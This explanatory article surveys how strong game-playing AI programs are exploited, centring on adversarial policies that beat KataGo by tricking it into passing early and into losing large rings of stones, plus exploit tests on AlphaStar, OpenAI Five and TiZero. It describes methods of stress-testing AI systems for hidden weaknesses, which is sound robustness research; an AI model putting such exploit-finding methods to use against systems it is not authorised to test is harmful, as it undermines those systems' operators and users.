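"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that strategies of middling skill can form very long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses strategies that no sensible person would adopt. In Go, each player first places stones on its own half of the board in an order that signals an identity number. Both players then consult a table, fixed in advance, that names the winner for each pair of numbers, and the player not named loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern, including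 one long cycle. Each half has 180 points, enough for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ identities, so Go has a cycle of at least that length.

The evidence for the narrow upper part comes from experiments. Czarnecki and colleagues took several small board games and created about 1,000 players for each, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead and changing its random choices. They included some players that tried to lose. They then calculated the unexploitable mixture of all these players, set aside the players in it as the strongest group, and repeated this with the rest until none were left. Large groups indicate many cycles, and the largest groups were in the middle. *JiangJun* (2023), which aims to master Chinese chess by tackling such cycles, analyzed over 10,000 games from an online platform and also found the most cycles at middle ratings.

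The Go boards in these experiments were only 3×3 and 4×4, however, far smaller than the usual 19×19.

Wang and colleagues trained opponents that beat KataGo at full-sized Go but lose to most amateurs. This is the opposite of the prediction they drew from the argument, which implies that self-play may run into cycles early in training but that a program as strong as KataGo has mostly left them behind. Anyone who can beat KataGo should then also beat the weaker players that KataGo beats.

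The spinning top may still hold, because KataGo may be further from perfect play than its superiority over people suggests, in a part of the top that is still wide. The experiments were also unlikely to find such opponents, because a search program with different random choices doesn't target one particular player's mistakes. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that a learner trained to beat certain opponents may find a very weak policy that beats them, and they suspect that cycles cause more trouble for learning programs than for people.

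They also prove a guarantee for training with a limited group of past versions, using a simplified top made of layers. Every policy beats all policies in the layers below it, and cycles occur only within a layer. The learner repeatedly replaces one member of the group with a new policy that beats the whole group. If it starts below the widest layer, it is sure to reach the highest layer only if the group is at least as large as the widest one.

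If Go had such layers, one of them would have to contain the whole long cycle, so the widest would contain at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. No program that starts from random moves could keep a group that large. Czarnecki and colleagues offer the result as an intuition for why smaller groups can work in practice. A program that starts by imitating good human play begins higher up, where the layers should be narrower.

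### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar trained in a large group of this kind, called a league. Berner and colleagues explain that its agents learned to beat particular subsets of the other agents, rather than playing only against themselves. Some agents, called exploiters, were trained to find strategies that the others couldn't counter. The final league contained 900 agents.

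Rock-paper-scissors shows why training against exploiters should help. If the main player drifts towards rock, an exploiter learns paper, and the main player then needs an answer to paper as well. The exploiter can be useful even if it loses to every other opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues report that cycles began to emerge in AlphaStar's league as exploiters joined. The earliest agents mostly lost, because they had never trained to defend themselves against the later agents, which had all trained to beat them.

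It is hard to tell how many gaps the league closed. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports 90 public test matches for the final AlphaStar. If one opponent in 200 knew a trick that always beat it, there would be a 64 percent chance that none of those opponents appeared in 90 matches.

### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI ran a much larger test with OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy a building in the other's base. The program played against its latest version in 80 percent of its training games and against older versions in the rest. Berner and colleagues compare this to fictitious play, but they used the latest policy rather than the average, so fictitious play's guarantee doesn't apply.

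On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. Five days later, OpenAI opened it to the public for a long weekend. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot, and it wanted to find out how exploitable OpenAI Five was (OpenAI, 2019).

OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4 percent. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, since people often left when they were losing. Without these, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 percent.

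Only 29 teams beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, for a total of 42 wins. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won 10 games and three others won three in a row. If every team had the same 0.6 percent chance of winning each game, a team would win three given games in a row about once in five million tries. These teams were either far better than most or had found something that worked repeatedly.

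Both explanations have some support. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so every team played the same version, and that teams repeated whatever had worked best for them. But the winners were also very good players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the 115 people who beat the program an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI put the top 5 percent of players at about 5,000 and above.

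Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that players had catalogued the program's weaknesses but that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-written bots. The limited results support him. It took 459 games for anyone to win, and the winners were experts rather than beginners using a trick. But people had only one weekend. Their games totaled 10.7 years of play, which OpenAI Five got through in about an hour of training at its average of 250 years a day. A computer opponent trained against it could have searched for exploits for much longer.

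Later in 2019, OpenAI trained a new version from scratch, called Rerun, which won over 98 percent of its games against the version that had beaten OG. By the formula above, the older version's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96. Yet Rerun won because it was a stronger player, not because it had found a trick. To distinguish a trick from greater strength, Wang and colleagues look for a cycle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker.

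### Searching for bad situations

Researchers can also look for weaknesses by changing the game a program plays. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an attacker to remove some of a player's legal options in small poker games. In the largest game, the player lost an average of 3.00 units per hand against this attacker, compared with 0.63 when options disappeared at random and 0.09 when none did. Kujur acknowledges that removing options changes the game. A policy that nobody can exploit under the normal rules could still lose badly when options are removed, so these losses don't measure exploitability in ordinary poker.

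*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) tested TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days, largely by self-play, to control a team in a simulated eleven-a-side football game. The paper's method, MADRID, keeps the rules and changes only the starting positions of the players and the ball, searching for those from which TiZero does worse than some other program would.

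The 51 comparison programs were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. MADRID divides the field into 160 cells. For each comparison program and each cell the ball can be in, it stores the arrangement of players and ball that is the worst it has found for TiZero. It then makes small random changes to a stored arrangement and keeps the new one if TiZero does even worse.

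To score an arrangement, MADRID lets the comparison program play against TiZero from there, and then lets TiZero play against itself. A goal counts as +1 for the side that scores and −1 for the other, and play stops after a goal or after 128 steps. The score is the difference

u(comparison program, TiZero) − u(TiZero, TiZero)

TiZero was better than every program in the group, so from random arrangements the other programs did slightly worse than it on average. In about 90 percent of the arrangements stored by the search, however, a program that was weaker overall did better than TiZero, and the comparison programs scored against TiZero about 70 percent of the time. A newer version can evidently beat an older one overall while playing some situations worse.

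The size of these gaps is less certain. Each score is an average over only four repetitions, and the search keeps the highest scores, so some arrangements were probably kept partly because of luck. Recordings of the games are more informative. They show TiZero passing to teammates who were clearly offside, shooting from narrow angles when a better position was available, and sometimes kicking the ball into its own goal.

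Most of these mistakes occurred in positions that MADRID had set up, and an opponent might be unable to create those positions in a normal match. One weakness was easier to exploit. TiZero's players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one recording, an opponent walked the ball past three defenders and scored.

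## How an opponent was trained to beat KataGo, and its first success by passing

To test how easily a strong Go program can be exploited, researchers can train an opponent to approximate a best response to it. They first stop the program from learning. It then responds to each situation by a fixed rule, like the rest of the game, so the opponent faces an ordinary one-player learning problem. Researchers call the opponent an adversarial policy and the program the victim. An adversarial policy can only make legal moves and cannot alter the victim, the rules or the stored position.

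### Winning without standing up

The method comes from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which tested it on simulated robots. In one game, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. In another, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finishing line. In a third, a sumo wrestler wins if the other falls first. Other researchers had trained the victims, the players under attack, by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for only 20 million, with a reward only at the end of a game, which was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

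The usual blocker, also trained by self-play, stopped the runner in 47 percent of games. The adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 percent, but never stood up. It dropped to the ground and lay there contorted. The adversarial goalkeeper didn't stand up either.

In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62 and 45 percent of games against two other victims, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The sumo results also depend on a rule change by Gleave and colleagues, who gave the win to the wrestler left standing if the other fell before being touched. The original game counted this as a draw.

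To test whether the blocker on the ground was physically in the way, the researchers hid it from the runner. The runner normally receives the positions of its opponent's joints, and they replaced these with fixed values from a typical starting position. Against the usual blocker, this raised the blocker's share of wins from 47 to 78 percent. But against the adversarial blocker, the blinded runner won 99 percent of games. It could easily have reached the line all along, and had failed because of how it reacted to the numbers describing the body on the ground.

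Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games against the runner, so unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough to confuse it, and the attacker had to learn which positions worked. In the penalty game, however, such opponents won 30 to 50 percent of the time. Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, which protected it from that blocker. But when they repeated the attack, they got a new blocker that beat the runner by physically getting in its way.

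These victims performed poorly by human standards, and a small error in one joint may be enough to topple a robot. A Go program is a harder target because it chooses among separate moves, and the strongest programs play better than any human.

### An exploiter for AlphaZero

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, attacked a replica of AlphaZero with an opponent that also used search. They first tested the method on two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where they could calculate a program's exploitability exactly. Against programs trained by a standard method, their exploiter achieved 93 and 97 percent of the maximum. The method is much slower than the exact calculation where one is possible. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, compared with 30 millionths of a second.

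In chess, the exploiter learned to beat a replica that had trained for 50,000 steps, but not one that had trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think it had no wins against the stronger versions to learn from. NetHack players face the same problem when they are rewarded for ascending.

The exploiter did much better in Go. It found a way to win at every level of search the researchers tried, although it needed more training when the replica searched more. Wang and colleagues report that, in a later version of the paper, it won 90 percent of games against the replica without search and 65 percent against the replica with 800 visits. The replica's strength is uncertain because it had never played a human. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with players of known strength, and their estimates for 800 visits range from about the world's top 300 to slightly above the best humans.

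According to the 2020 version, the exploiter won through the scoring at the end of the game. It played on until the board was nearly full, and then both sides passed. The computer counted this as a win for the exploiter, but human players would have removed its dead stones and given the game to AlphaZero. The replica's value network predicted a certain win for the replica until the end. Its policy network gave passing such a low probability that the search didn't examine it until very late. In one game the search eventually lowered its estimate for passing to 0.23, where 1 is a certain win, but it had already visited that move so many times that the program still passed.

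### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues combined both ideas to attack KataGo. They assumed that the attacker could run a copy of KataGo and evaluate any position with its network, but could not read the network's parameters. This assumption is realistic for an open-source program and might also hold for a commercial one that customers can run. KataGo's parameters stayed fixed throughout.

The training process is called victim-play. The attacker plays KataGo instead of itself, and learns only from positions where it is the attacker's turn. Ordinary self-play can use positions from both sides because both are the same program. Here, training on KataGo's moves would have taught the attacker to imitate KataGo.

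The attacker also needed a different search from AlphaZero's, which uses one network to suggest moves for both sides. That makes sense in self-play, but it would prepare the attacker for an opponent that plays like itself. Wang and colleagues therefore use two networks. When the search looks ahead, it uses the attacker's network in the usual way for the attacker's moves and picks KataGo's moves at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy network.

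This sampling variant models KataGo almost exactly when KataGo plays without search. It is less accurate when KataGo searches, because search can change the move its network initially selected. A recursive variant fixes this by running KataGo's own search on each of KataGo's turns in the imagined continuation. The computation required grows in proportion to KataGo's visits. An attacker using 600 visits needs roughly 4,800 evaluations per move if KataGo uses 8 visits, and about 2.5 million if KataGo uses 4,096.

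The attacker's network started from random parameters because the researchers' own assumptions ruled out copying KataGo's. They also hoped that a random start would lead the attacker to find weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. But a network with random parameters loses almost every game to KataGo, so the attacker faced the same difficulty as the chess exploiter.

The attacker could learn from lost games as well as won ones, because KataGo's training method trains the network to make extra predictions, such as which player will own each point on the board. Wang and colleagues also helped it learn by using a curriculum, a sequence of opponents of increasing strength. KataGo's training history is public, so they could begin with an early version and move on to a later one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. For the first attack they used six versions, starting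 from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, all without search. A later curriculum also raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

### Why the attacker must be a bad player

A high win rate wouldn't by itself show that victim-play had found a weakness. A stronger program would win too, as Rerun did in Dota 2, and anyone can get one by training KataGo for longer or letting it search more deeply. Wang and colleagues therefore report how much computation the attacker used. But an attacker that used little computation could still win through ordinary strength if somebody invented a much more efficient way to train Go programs. Wang and colleagues say that might be an important result, but they would hesitate to call it an attack.

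So they also require non-transitivity, meaning that a player who loses to KataGo beats the attacker. For the first attacker, this player was Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of his co-authors work, records on its *Human games* page that he won one game by 314.5 points and another by 253.5, on a board of 361 points.

The attacker had a slight disadvantage in these games because its search used KataGo to predict Wang's moves. The researchers doubt that this made much difference, since their attackers often did badly even against other versions of KataGo. The first attacker's win rate against the version it had started training on fell to around 22 percent as it specialised in beating the latest version.

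### The pass attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9 percent, against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Judging by its results on a Go server, that network without search is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Its exploitability without search is therefore at least 0.998, if the two programs took each colour equally often. The attacker trained on about 92,000 games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. Its training used the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a type of graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

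The opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last stone in these games, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent. On average, KataGo predicted a victory by 134.5 points when it was one pass away from losing by 86.3. The opponent's own network estimated its win rate at 98.6 percent, very close to the true figure, so a network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network hadn't learned to do so because no similar positions came up in self-play.

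Exploiting part of the weakness required no training. The researchers wrote a simple program that places stones at random as near the edge of the board as it can, and passes as soon as passing would win. It beat KataGo in 45 percent of games in which KataGo played Black without search. An earlier version of KataGo, the attacker's first training opponent, lost every game to this program and to one that played random moves anywhere. The attacker, which started with random parameters, may therefore have found its first wins quite easily. But the simple programs mostly depended on the 6.5 bonus points that White gets for moving second, while the trained attacker won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

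The attack became much less effective when KataGo used search. The sampling variant's win rate fell from 100 percent against KataGo without search to 15.3 percent when KataGo used 8 visits. The recursive variant won 87.8 percent of games at 8 visits but only 8 percent at 16, and neither variant could exploit KataGo at 32 or more. Giving the attacker more visits didn't help.

Search is a good remedy for this particular mistake because the refutation is only one move, the opponent's pass. Without search, KataGo relies on its network's estimate that passing is safe. If it searches, it can look ahead to the opponent passing in reply, which ends the game, and calculate the exact result from the rules.

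### Who won the final position

In the position shown in FAR AI's *Pass attack*, the attacker has walled off one corner, which contains none of KataGo's stones. KataGo surrounds the rest of the board, which is much larger, but the attacker has scattered weak stones across it. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so, and the attacker passes too.

The game is then scored by the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without judging whether a stone could survive.

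score = a player's stones on the board + the empty points that connect only to that player's stones

An empty area that connects to stones of both colours counts for neither player. So one weak stone can stop a large area around it from counting, as long as the stone is still on the board when the game ends.

Suppose the attacker plays Black and owns a corner of 116 points, counting its stones and the empty points behind them. The other 245 points hold 68 white stones, 45 scattered black stones and 132 empty points that all connect to both colours. These invented numbers give results close to the averages in the 250 games.

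| | Tromp-Taylor | Two human players |
|---|---|---|
| Black's corner | 116 | 116 |
| Black's scattered stones | 45 | 0 |
| White's stones | 68 | 68 |
| Rest of White's area | 0 | 177 |
| White's bonus for moving second | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Result | Black wins by 86.5 | White wins by 135.5 |

At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner couldn't save them, and remove them before counting. Here they would remove all 45 scattered black stones, and the whole area would belong to White. If Black disagreed, the players would resume play or ask a referee to decide. White would capture the stones if play resumed, so Black would gain nothing by disagreeing.

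### The dispute over the scoring

Many Go players thought the attack had won on a technicality. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of them argued that KataGo had correctly treated the black stones as dead and passed because it had nothing more to gain. On this view, the researchers had scored the game by different rules from the ones KataGo was playing by. Another commenter thought KataGo deserved congratulations for playing by the rules that people care about.

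KataGo did not train under human scoring, which would have made the objection decisive. Its training games used several sets of rules, all with automatic scoring, and the network receives the rules in force as part of its input. Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules that was at least as common in training as any other. They had also switched off KataGo's option to pass early as a courtesy to human opponents.

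Some critics pointed out that this version differed from the original Tromp-Taylor rules. In KataGo's training, a player didn't have to capture dead stones inside territory whose surrounding stones were "pass-alive", meaning the opponent couldn't capture them even if their owner passed on every turn. This might have taught KataGo to leave dead stones alone. But its surrounding stones in the published games weren't pass-alive, so the exception didn't apply and KataGo would have lost under either version. The player who had accused the researchers of scoring a different game looked into this and withdrew the claim.

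Tony Wang agreed with critics that the attacker won by a technicality, but said it was "a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of". One commenter found this too strong, because although training could in principle have taught the network about such positions, they may have been too rare in self-play for it to learn much about them. This is mostly compatible with the researchers' own explanation. A sensible opponent doesn't scatter dozens of hopeless stones across enemy territory, so a program that only plays itself seldom has to decide whether it can safely pass there.

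David Wu, KataGo's creator, confirmed that the network alone was vulnerable. According to the same commenter, who was following a discussion among computer-Go developers, this didn't trouble Wu, because the mistake occurred only in artificial situations and search fixed it almost completely. Wu also reported that he couldn't get KataGo to pass in the published positions with even a tiny amount of search, which is hard to reconcile with the attacker's 87.8 percent win rate at 8 visits. The commenter suggested that the two sides might have used different versions of the program, or that the code for running matches might have a bug.

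The notes for a later KataGo release, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, describe a related problem. When the network badly misjudges a position, the search may try passing, and the opponent's pass in reply can keep the search from correcting the error. The release added what the notes call a "crude hack" against this, which is on by default when people play against KataGo or use it for analysis.

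Wu is right that the attack was little threat to ordinary users, who nearly always run KataGo with more visits than the attacker could handle. But the network's prediction was far off, by about 220 points on average, in positions that a human beginner could have won by continuing to play. A critic on Twitter objected that the weakness of simple self-play was textbook material, but the researchers answered that most machine-learning experts they had asked beforehand expected the attack to fail.

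### A rule against early passing

To stop the attack, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo's code. According to FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, KataGo may not pass until it has no legal moves left outside its own territory. Territory here means areas that its pass-alive stones surround, which a standard algorithm from 1976 can identify. The rule also forbids KataGo from playing inside that territory, because if it couldn't pass, it might otherwise fill in its own space until the opponent could capture its stones.

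With the rule added, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against KataGo without search. The rule left KataGo's network unchanged, so this confirms that early passing caused its defeats. The researchers describe the defended program as about as strong as the original, but it was probably slightly weaker. It won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

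The rule also makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents, and lose some positions that it used to win. In a seki, stones of both colours stand next to shared empty points, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is often to pass, but the defended KataGo has to play. In one example, the original program passed and won by 8.5 points, while the defended one gave up its stones and lost by 25.5. Another attacker, trained starting from the parameters of an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the defended program but lost to the original.

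Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker from random parameters against the defended program, and it found a different weakness. Even when it used search, KataGo could fail to detect that a ring-shaped group of its own stones was about to be captured.

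## The cyclic attack on KataGo

A liberty is an empty point directly next to a stone. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group and share their liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. If a group encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, the opponent can't fill both at once, so the group is safe for the rest of the game.

Wang and colleagues' second attacker wins by capturing one huge group. KataGo builds this group in a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then fails to defend it while the attacker surrounds it from outside.

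### How the trap closes

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which the attacker played White against KataGo with the passing rule and 1,600 visits. The attacker opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent. A strong human would also have preferred KataGo's position. At move 20, the attacker began to form a small square group in one quarter of the board. Most players would have considered these stones dead. Elsewhere the attacker played close to the edge and left the centre to KataGo.

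From move 74, the attacker used the "dead" stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left, which had formed a ring around the small group. The encirclement took more than 100 moves. KataGo could still have saved the ring with one simple move, and would then have won by a huge margin. The expert thinks a person who had played for a few months might have found that move. KataGo missed it, and after the attacker's move 189 nothing could save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves.

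The trap needs the stones inside the ring, because without them the ring would enclose enough empty space to make two eyes. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how human players can set the trap with an inner group that has just enough room to live, so KataGo can't remove it.

In most games that the attacker wins, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In one game the researchers picked at random, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The attacker's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

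### Results with and without search

The attacker used 600 visits per move in every game in this table. The passing rule is the one the researchers had added to stop the pass attack.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Attacker's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 1,007 | 95.7% |
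| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Off | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Off | 50 | 36 | 72% |

The attacker did at least as well against KataGo with the rule switched off. This matters because the rule makes KataGo play some positions oddly, and the attacker might have learned to exploit that. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the drop from 82 to 72 percent could be due to chance. Ten million visits is far beyond ordinary use, since a single move takes over an hour on a fast home computer.

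White's bonus of 6.5 points rules out draws, so a win rate converts directly into a bound on exploitability. Against plain KataGo with 4,096 visits, the attacker's average result was

0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946

KataGo's exploitability at this setting is therefore at least about 0.946 if the players took each colour equally often. At ten million visits, the same calculation gives 0.44.

Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 processor, more than a hundred times the compute used for the pass attacker. The total is about 14 percent of the compute that the researchers estimate went into training KataGo. They describe their estimate as a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller.

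After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was beating KataGo with search turned off by luring it into forming large groups with few liberties. Most of these groups weren't rings, and a moderate amount of search was enough to defeat the attack. From about 270 million steps the attacker mostly used rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million.

An early version of KataGo coped better with the large-group attack than later, stronger versions did. The researchers think it made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group. They doubt that it detected the danger. The strongest version made fewer unnecessary defensive moves, which is normally better play.

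### Why more search doesn't solve it

Search almost completely stopped KataGo from passing too early, because the refutation was one move away. But a doomed ring of stones may survive for many moves, and search has to follow the right line of play to the capture before applying the rules can correct the network's estimate.

The expert chose ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker to see how much search KataGo would need to find a winning move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, and with 1,600 visits it had chosen a losing move. KataGo preferred a winning move in two positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

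As its training opponents searched more deeply, the attacker learned to set traps that take longer to close. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 of the attacker's wins against the weaker search, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 wins by the fully trained attacker against ten million visits.

The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and raised the limit to a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. They conclude that search makes KataGo more robust, but that no practical amount of search can remove the weakness.

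### A novice completes the cycle

Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the pass attacker, also beat the cyclic attacker. FAR AI records that he won by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. He had beaten the pass attacker by over 250 points, so the cyclic attacker is evidently stronger, though still weak.

The researchers also let the public play the attacker for a month on KGS, an online Go server. It played more than 2,300 games and ended with a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice's level. This gives the cycle of strength they were looking for, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and a novice beats the attacker.

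The cycle makes sense because the attacker gives up most of the board to set its trap and has almost nothing left if the trap fails. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of game records, includes ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5. A novice who doesn't build the ring, or who notices the attacker surrounding it, can win comfortably.

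### Other programs, and a human attacker

The researchers also tested the attacker against two other strong Go programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves during these games, so its opponents often played moves it had not predicted.

These low rates are still notable because a weaker version of ELF had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Wang calculated, in a reply to comments on the explainer, that a player who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top human would rank in about the top 250. The attacker wins that often against a program stronger than any human, yet it loses to Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur. It also won its games against the other programs by capturing rings, so they evidently share the weakness.

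Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, then learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. According to the explainer, he is about a sixth-dan amateur, comparable to an international master in chess. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits, without computer help during play. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, the strongest program available there at the time. It was a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. A human attacker therefore also has to secure a fair share of the rest of the board.

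Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a handicap, meaning extra stones on the board before the game starts. He tried three, five and nine stones and won every time. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent.

Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. People can't memorise the attacker's network, so they must have learned a general plan from its games. Carrying out the plan still takes a good player, and the explainer warns that most readers probably couldn't do it.

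### What goes wrong inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared how KataGo's network responds to pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair contained a complete ring, and in the other they had broken the ring by moving a stone or changing the colour of one or two. In one pair from a real game, breaking the ring changed the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

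The network processes a position in about 40 layers. Each layer produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board when the ring was broken, and no channel in earlier layers changed comparably. The same channels also differed between the original network and a version trained on ring positions. They hardly changed when the researchers altered a stone in a position whose ring was already broken.

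The researchers suggest that the error may start before layer 26 and show most clearly in that layer's channels. When they compared the original network with the retrained one layer by layer, the differences became pronounced from about layer 16 and were especially strong from layer 21.

David Wu offered an explanation in the comments on the explainer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. News about one end of a group therefore has to travel to the other end step by step, through many layers. Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing totals along the stones of a group, with each stone adding its own liberties to the total it receives. For totals travelling in one direction, this amounts to

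mᵢ(t + 1) = ℓᵢ + mᵢ₋₁(t)

where ℓᵢ is the number of liberties next to stone i, and mᵢ(t) is the total that stone i passes on after t steps. Another set of totals travels the other way.

Suppose 20 stones form a line and have four liberties between them. A stone in the middle with no liberties of its own receives a total from each side, and the two totals correctly add up to four. Now suppose the same 20 stones and four liberties form a ring. The totals have no end to stop at, so they keep going round. After 40 steps they have gone round twice, and the same stone receives eight from each side, or 16 in all. If the group surrounding the ring has eight liberties, the ring is losing the race to capture the other group first, but the count of 16 makes it look certain to win.

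These numbers are invented, but they show how a method that works on ordinary groups could badly overrate a ring. To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already included, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity.

KataGo would have gained little in self-play from learning to judge whether large rings of stones were safe. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't otherwise safe occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Even if KataGo lost every one of those games, learning to win them would raise its average result by at most 0.002, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The actual gain was probably smaller still, because when a ring did appear in self-play, the opponent would also have rated it as safe and been unlikely to attack it.

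Wu is more than 70 percent confident that this account is broadly right. The explainer had objected that KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group, so miscounting alone couldn't explain its errors. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. In his tests, breaking the ring often removed the error, even if the inner group remained surrounded, and the error didn't depend on whether the liberties were inside or outside. He also found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which all use convolutions, badly misjudge rings.

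This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but weaker evidence for the double counting, because nobody has shown that the channels in layer 26 hold liberty counts.

Wang asked whether convolutions or self-play caused the vulnerability. In Wu's account, both contribute, because convolutions make the wrong method easy to learn and the program seldom loses self-play games by using it. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that a later attacker won 78 percent of games against a Go program built without convolutions, so replacing them isn't enough to make a program robust.

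### An opponent that cannot learn

A critic can fairly call the contest lopsided because KataGo's parameters stayed fixed throughout. A human professional who lost a large ring of stones would be wary of rings in the next game, whereas JBXKata005 fell for the same plan 15 times.

Wang and colleagues answer that people normally use such programs with fixed parameters. They also point out that this already raises ordinary human ratings against programs, because people can play the same program repeatedly and adjust.

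A fixed opponent makes a weakness easier to find and lets an attacker exploit it repeatedly, but it doesn't create the weakness. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were not used to train the attacker, yet both lost some games to it.

Training KataGo on its defeats has not fixed the problem, which makes the objection much weaker. After Wu added ring positions to its training, the original attacker stopped winning against versions that used a modest amount of search. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newly trained attacker used larger rings to win 56 percent of games against an updated KataGo with 65,536 visits.

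### Positions that normal play avoids

Large vulnerable rings are rare. According to Wu, a notable case appears in top professional play only once every few years, and it usually makes the news in the Go world. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did. The weakness is therefore unlikely to affect someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games.

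But an opponent who wants to win can make the position arise. The attacker plays legal moves from an empty board, and KataGo completes the ring itself. Wang and colleagues contrast this with work by Lan and others, who made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to a position. A real opponent cannot make KataGo play those moves. Pelrine could produce a ring in game after game by legal play alone.

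The rarity of rings also helps explain why the weakness lasted so long. Years of ordinary games tested KataGo mostly on the kinds of positions that had already come up in its training.

### Whether people have such weak spots too

Another objection compares KataGo with a human player. A commenter on the explainer imagined someone querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a line of play that beats him. The commenter thought it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten Carlsen.

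The explainer's author replied that players already prepare this way, using a computer to study an opponent's games. If the computer finds a refutation of the opponent's favourite opening, the win still counts as the player's. A player can't memorise every continuation, so the computer has to provide an idea that the player can understand and apply.

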